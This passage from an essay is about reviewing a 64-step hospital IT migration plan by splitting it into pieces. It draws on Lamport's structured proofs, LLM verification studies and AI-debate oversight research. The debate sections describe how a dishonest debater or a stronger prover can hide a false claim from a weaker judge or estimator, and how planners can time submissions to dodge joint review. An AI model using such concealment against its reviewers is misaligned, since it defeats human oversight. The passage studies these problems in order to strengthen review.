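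The rule against segmentation still applies after these rulings. FERC had authority over all four upgrades in the 2014 case, so the new limit would not have excused it from considering them together. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Decision in Seven County* predicts that challenges over segmentation will continue, because the Supreme Court accepted that some projects are closely related, such as a ski resort and houses built next to it at the same time. But a similar challenge would probably be harder to win today, because the regulation behind the 2014 ruling is gone and judges must now accept where an agency draws the line if its choice is reasonable and manageable.

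### Which flaws the legal tests catch

The independent-utility test would catch the hospital's laboratory gap. Locking the old system is pointless unless the new one takes over, so a reviewer would have to consider actions 22 and 43 together. The test would not catch the deleted backups, because action 30 is useful for freeing storage space whether or not anyone carries out action 58. A reviewer needs to know whether one action is safe given the other, which the test doesn't measure.

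It also misses harms that add up. Each of the eight outages could belong to a worthwhile job, and together they would still leave the wards without their records for 40 minutes. The European emphasis on combined effects works better here, provided that somebody adds them up. A planner could also use timing to get around the tests. According to JD Supra's *Timing Is Almost Everything*, after the 2014 ruling FERC began to consider how far along a company's other proposals were when deciding whether to review them together. Under that approach, a planner could keep two related steps from being reviewed together by submitting the second one late.

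The tests can also group too much together when applied to a single plan. Almost nothing in the hospital's plan would be worth doing if the new system never opened, so all 64 actions count as one project under the independent-utility test. The law can stop someone from presenting part of a project as the whole, but it doesn't help a reviewer divide the whole into readable pieces, so the hospital still needs its dependency list.

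## Reviewing at several levels and splitting on demand

The hospital's reviewers could start with large steps and split only the ones they can't judge, instead of using one step size for the whole plan. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, has used a similar layered structure for mathematical proofs since the early 1990s.

### Lamport's hierarchical proofs

Lamport (1993), in *How to Write a Proof*, sets out a proof as a short numbered list of statements. Each statement has its own proof underneath, which may be another numbered list. One example proves that no fraction r satisfies r² = 2. It assumes that there is one and looks for a contradiction. The top level has four lines:

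1. r = m/n, where m and n are whole numbers with no common divisor above 1.
2. 2 divides m.
3. 2 divides n.
4. Q.E.D.

A reader can check this level without knowing why 2 divides m. They only need to see that the first three lines, if true, contradict each other. They can then open line 2 and check its proof the same way.

Every list has to end with the Q.E.D. line, where the writer explains why the lines above it prove the goal. *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (Lamport, 2011) shows what can go wrong without this line, using a four-sentence proof from a respected calculus textbook. The proof picks two points in an interval and shows that a function is higher at the second, but omits why this proves that the function is increasing, so the reader has to work that out. The gap is harmless here, but a reader who checked each sentence separately would not find it.

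Lamport recommends expanding a proof until its lowest statements are obvious, then going one level further. In his experience, most errors come from stopping too early. Lists of about four to ten lines are usually the easiest to read.

The evidence for this method is anecdotal. About 20 years after finding an error in a textbook proof of a well-known theorem, Lamport reread the proof several times and could see nothing wrong with it. He found the error within minutes of starting to rewrite it as a structured proof. When Lamport and Martín Abadi rewrote the proofs for a joint paper, they found a serious mistake in almost every one, although the theorems were correct. Another mathematician tried the method on the textbook proof and missed the error until he typed up his version for Lamport to read. Lamport concludes that structure makes avoiding errors "possible, not inevitable".

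In all of these cases, people found the errors while writing out the details themselves, so a reviewer may not find as many by reading someone else's structured proof. The hospital may learn more by asking a reviewer to write out what a doubtful step does than by giving them the planner's breakdown of it.

### From proofs to plans

To review a plan this way, the hospital needs a goal for every step it might split. For actions 13 to 16, the goal could be "every drug on a patient's old list is on the new list at the same dose". If reviewers split this parent step into smaller child steps, they should approve the parent only if each child is sound and the children together achieve the goal. The second check, the combination review, serves the same purpose as the Q.E.D. line. Its reviewer reads the children's goals and interface statements rather than all their actions.

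Lamport's proofs have something like interface statements too. A line can list what its proof may assume and must show, and those assumptions apply only inside that proof. Lamport also limits what a line may cite. A line inside part 3 can cite part 2 as a whole, but not a line within part 2. Under the same rule, action 58 could rely on what an earlier step guarantees, but not on an individual action within that step. Anything that other steps need would then have to appear in an interface statement, where the combination reviewer can see it.

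The combination review is harder for a plan than for a proof because a later action can undo an earlier one, while a proved statement stays true. For example, the hospital has a complete backup only until action 30 deletes it. The reviewer therefore has to check that each guarantee lasts as long as another step needs it.

The planner shouldn't be the only person who writes the goals. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a checker that passed all 42 of its unit tests but failed in use because the language model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems. The hospital could take its top-level goals from what the wards need on Monday morning.

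A reviewer can also apply Lamport's extra level below the elementary actions. Even if "load the result" seems obvious, the reviewer can ask the planner which rows get loaded and what happens to the rest. The answer would show that action 16 skips every row without a drug code.

### A splitting algorithm

The hospital could review its plan as follows:

1. Two reviewers separately read a coarse step with its goal and interface statement. Each approves it, rejects it with a reason, or says they are unsure.
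2. If both approve, the step passes. If both reject it, it goes back to the planner.
3. If either is unsure, or they disagree, someone splits the step where few dependencies cross, and reviewers judge the pieces in the same way.
4. Splitting stops at the size below which smaller pieces no longer help reviewers catch more flaws. If they are still unsure at that size, they ask the planner for more detail or bring in someone with different knowledge.
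5. Once all the pieces pass, two reviewers check the combination.

An objection stays open until someone answers it, even if every piece later passes. Otherwise, splitting the plan would become a way to outvote the one reviewer who noticed a problem. The hospital also has to choose in advance the size at which splitting stops, because nobody can tell during a real review whether smaller pieces would have revealed more flaws.

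Suppose actions 1 to 16 form one branch of the plan, and its only flaw is that actions 14 and 16 together delete drugs from patients' lists. One reviewer approves the branch. The other isn't sure what happens to drugs with old codes, so the hospital splits the branch into four steps of four actions each. Both reviewers approve the first three steps but reject the last, because they can now compare actions 14 and 16 closely. The planner corrects that step, and the reviewers check the four steps in combination.

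That takes 12 verdicts: two on the branch, eight on its pieces and two on the combination, not counting the second review of the corrected step. Reviewing the 16 actions one at a time would take 32 verdicts. Each action would probably pass, and the flaw would get through unless a review of the combination caught it. That review would bring the total to 34.

The next table extends the count to the whole plan, which has four branches of 16 actions each. As before, a reviewer needs three minutes to get oriented for each verdict and one minute to read each action. Reading an interface statement also takes a minute. Every row includes combination reviews.

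| How the hospital reviews the plan | Verdicts | Total reviewer time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts with 16 actions, splits one branch into fours | 20 | 236 minutes |
| Starts with 16 actions, splits all four branches into fours | 50 | 446 minutes |
| Uses steps of four throughout | 42 | 294 minutes |
| Uses single actions throughout | 138 | 678 minutes |

Starting with whole branches saves time only if most of them don't need splitting. Two reviewers take 38 minutes to read a branch of 16 actions, and 70 minutes to review it in groups of four and check the combination. If more than about 46% of branches need splitting, the hospital would save time by starting with groups of four. The time in the first row is low partly because the reviewers never read three-quarters of the plan closely, which is a problem if they were wrong to feel sure about that part.

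### Choosing the size and the context

*Graph of Verification*, by Fang and colleagues, treats the size of each piece and the amount of context as separate choices. The method represents reasoning as a network that links each statement to the statements it relies on. It checks every premise before its conclusion and stops at the first error. A piece can be a single statement or a block of neighbouring statements, as long as the block forms a complete unit, such as a paragraph.

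For formal reasoning, the researchers arranged the sums described earlier in triangles, where each row holds the sums of neighbouring pairs from the row before. They made 500 triangles of each size and changed one digit in about half of them. Language models then checked either the whole triangle or one addition at a time. The scores below, out of 100, combine the share of correct triangles that the model accepted and the share of flawed ones in which it found the first error.

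| Additions in the triangle | 1 | 6 | 15 | 28 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B, whole triangle | 99.6 | 93.3 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one addition at a time | 98.7 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole triangle | 82.3 | 89.5 | 72.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one addition at a time | 97.1 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 70.7 |

As length increased, the larger model's score hardly changed when it checked one addition at a time, but roughly halved when it checked whole triangles. The amount checked at once doesn't explain all of the difference between the methods. A triangle with one addition can't be split, yet the smaller model scored 15 points higher on such triangles with the method meant for single additions. The simpler wording of the request probably helped.

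For informal reasoning, they compared the paragraph-by-paragraph checks mentioned earlier with a single reading of the whole solution. Six models tried three sets of problems. Checking by paragraph gave a higher score in 17 of the 18 comparisons and the same score in the other. These are the results for the hardest set, which contained 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems:

| Checker | First error found, whole solution | First error found, by paragraph | False alarms, whole solution | False alarms, by paragraph |
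| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 30% | 54% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31% | 42% | 24% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22% | 55% | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 49% | 12% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31% | 57% | 10% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 47% | 58% | 29% | 33% |

All six models found more errors when they checked by paragraph, but four also raised more false alarms. Llama's false alarm rate more than tripled. The hospital could likewise get more false alarms if it asked for more verdicts on the same text.

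This comparison is more relevant to the hospital than the triangles are, because the models still had the earlier text as context. It suggests that asking for a verdict on each part can help even when reviewers read nearly as much as before. However, the researchers' instructions described all the earlier paragraphs as correct, so if the checker missed an error, it had to treat that error as fact when judging later paragraphs. The hospital shouldn't tell its reviewers that earlier steps are sound just because someone approved them.

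The researchers chose the size of the pieces by hand for each kind of task, so the method doesn't split on demand. Checking in pieces took about 3.6 times the resources of a single reading on school-level problems and 9.5 times on the triangles.

### Confident mistakes

The main objection to splitting on demand is that it relies on reviewers knowing when they don't understand an action well enough to judge it. A reviewer who has never thought about restoring the old system won't feel unsure about action 30, which deletes the backups, so they will approve it and nobody will review it again.

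Suppose that when a coarse step has a flaw, reviewers catch it 60% of the time, feel unsure 30% of the time and confidently approve the step 10% of the time. If the smaller pieces then reveal 90% of the flaws in the unsure cases, the overall miss rate is

$$10\% + 30\%\times 10\% = 13\%$$

Perfect review of the smaller pieces would lower this only to 10%, because the confident mistakes never reach that stage. The trained splitter described earlier had a related weakness, since it sometimes made a judge more confident without making it more accurate. Agreement between reviewers isn't a reliable sign that they are right either. Kohli's nine language models were wrong on 9% of the sentences they all agreed on.

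One remedy is to also split a random sample of the confidently approved steps. If the hospital split one in five of them, the miss rate in the example would fall only to about 11%. More importantly, the hospital would start to learn how often confident approvals are wrong.

Another option is to ignore confidence. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a method that checks a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. It rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error and otherwise keeps splitting. With n rounds, a proof needs at most 2^n − 1 checks. This was the most efficient method tested in the paper. For the hospital's plan, five rounds would go from the whole plan down to pieces of four actions, with up to 31 checks. Every part would get a close reading, and the larger pieces would let reviewers see actions 30 and 58 together. But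 if each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a sound plan would fail 27% of the time.

### When nobody can find the wrong step

Sometimes people know that a plan or argument is wrong but can't find the faulty part, however finely they split it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this in 2020 while studying debate as a way to oversee AI. In these debates, two sides argue about an answer and break it into smaller claims, and a less expert judge decides. People arguing for a wrong answer could often build a long argument whose error neither side could find. This became known as the obfuscated-arguments problem.

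*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test can show both sides that the number isn't prime, so at least one range must contain a factor, but finding which one could take an impractical amount of computing. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because the false claim is no easier to spot among the smaller ranges.

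The splitting algorithm would work badly on such an argument. Reviewers would be equally unsure about every piece, so they would split everything down to the smallest size and still find nothing. Evidence against the whole plan should count even if nobody can say which step is to blame. If a rehearsal showed that 2% of prescriptions disappear during the move, the hospital should reject the plan, although reviewers could find no fault in any step.

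### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues propose a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and predicts whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that claim and continues this way until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

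If the prover has hidden one false claim among 64 and neither side knows which one it is, the estimator can give each claim a 1/64 chance of being false. The prover can't exploit this, because any claim it picks is probably true and the estimate for it is off by only 1/64. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can resist a dishonest prover this way, on average, with not much more computing power than the prover has.

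The proof that an honest prover can win also requires that the prover be able to answer every smaller claim correctly and that the argument be stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the main claim. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the researchers later corrected the error. The method rejects an honest argument that isn't stable, which is safe but could mean rejecting a good plan.

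*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a shorter account of the method. In the comments, Barnes writes that the method doesn't solve the examples from the 2020 work, and that the stability condition excludes any argument that needs every step to be correct. Irving adds that the estimator has to know what the prover knows, and that a much stronger prover could hide things from it. Both problems apply to the hospital's plan, because one bad action can ruin it and the planner knows more than the reviewers.

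Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, put a number on this difficulty. In their version, the second debater picks a smaller claim to examine at random, with more weight on some claims than others. It can also win by showing that the argument depends too heavily on individual claims. They measure this dependence with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. If the main claim is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to a false smaller claim. After d rounds, the chance of exposing the error is at least

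$$\rho^{-d}$$

For example, suppose someone says that 66 of 99 studies support a treatment, when most of the 99 do not. At least 17 of the 66 claims must be false, so a random check has about a one in four chance of finding a false one, and ρ is about 4. If the conclusion requires all n claims to be true, ρ is n, because a single false claim is enough to make the conclusion wrong.

A plan in which all 64 actions have to work is the second kind of argument. Dividing it into four parts, each part into four steps and each step into four actions gives ρ = 4 in each of three rounds. The guaranteed chance of reaching the bad action is therefore 1/4³, or one in 64, which the hospital could match by picking an action at random. Li and colleagues also prove that no debate method can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. A reviewer who knows where computer moves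 usually go wrong may do better on average, but has no guarantee against a planner who hides a flaw somewhere unusual.

The hospital can check all 64 actions, so it doesn't need a shortcut. For a much longer plan, it may be easier to make the plan more tolerant of mistakes. Suppose the wards have three separate copies of the medication lists and need only one. They would be left without a list only if all three copies failed, and a careful check of any copy would then reveal the problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving likewise show that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence for a claim. The copies would have to be independent too, which they wouldn't be if all three came from the same faulty export.

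### Choosing a starting size with planted flaws

The hospital can estimate how often its reviewers are confidently wrong by planting known flaws in plans from earlier moves and recording how reviewers respond. It could present each plan in steps of 4 actions, in steps of 16, and as a single block of 64. Different reviewers should see each version, since anyone who has already found a flaw will recognise it. The reviewers should get the same interface statements as in a real review, and some plans should have no planted flaws so that the hospital can count false alarms.

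Half the planted flaws could be mistakes in a single action, such as a wrong unit. The other half should be conflicts between two actions, some close together in the plan and some far apart. The hospital should use the same flaws at every size.

Suppose it plants 60 flaws and gets these invented results:

| Reviewers' response to the flaw | Steps of 4 | Steps of 16 | One block of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
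| Caught it | 43 | 36 | 12 |
| Unsure | 7 | 18 | 24 |
| Confidently approved the plan | 10 | 6 | 24 |

Steps of four are best if each step gets only one review. If the hospital splits steps on demand, 16 may be a better starting size, because the 18 unsure cases will get a closer look and only six flaws have already escaped. The difference between six and ten could easily be due to chance, so the hospital would need to plant more flaws to choose between those sizes. But it has good evidence against starting with the whole block. It could choose the stopping size in the same way, by giving new reviewers the 18 unsure cases in smaller and smaller pieces and seeing when the number of flaws caught stops rising.

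Even a perfect result has limits. If reviewers catch all 60 flaws, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

If their true miss rate were 5%, they would still catch 60 flaws in a row about 4.6% of the time. With one miss in 60, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 8%. If 30 of the flaws were internal and 30 were boundary flaws, catching all of them would give a limit of about 10% for each kind. To lower the limit to 1%, the hospital would need 299 flaws and no misses.

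These limits also assume that the planted flaws are independent and similar to the ones a real plan would contain. Planting sixty wrong units would show very little about whether reviewers can spot a deleted backup. The hospital could make its test more realistic by reusing flaws found only after earlier plans had passed review, but it still can't plant a kind of flaw that nobody there has thought of.
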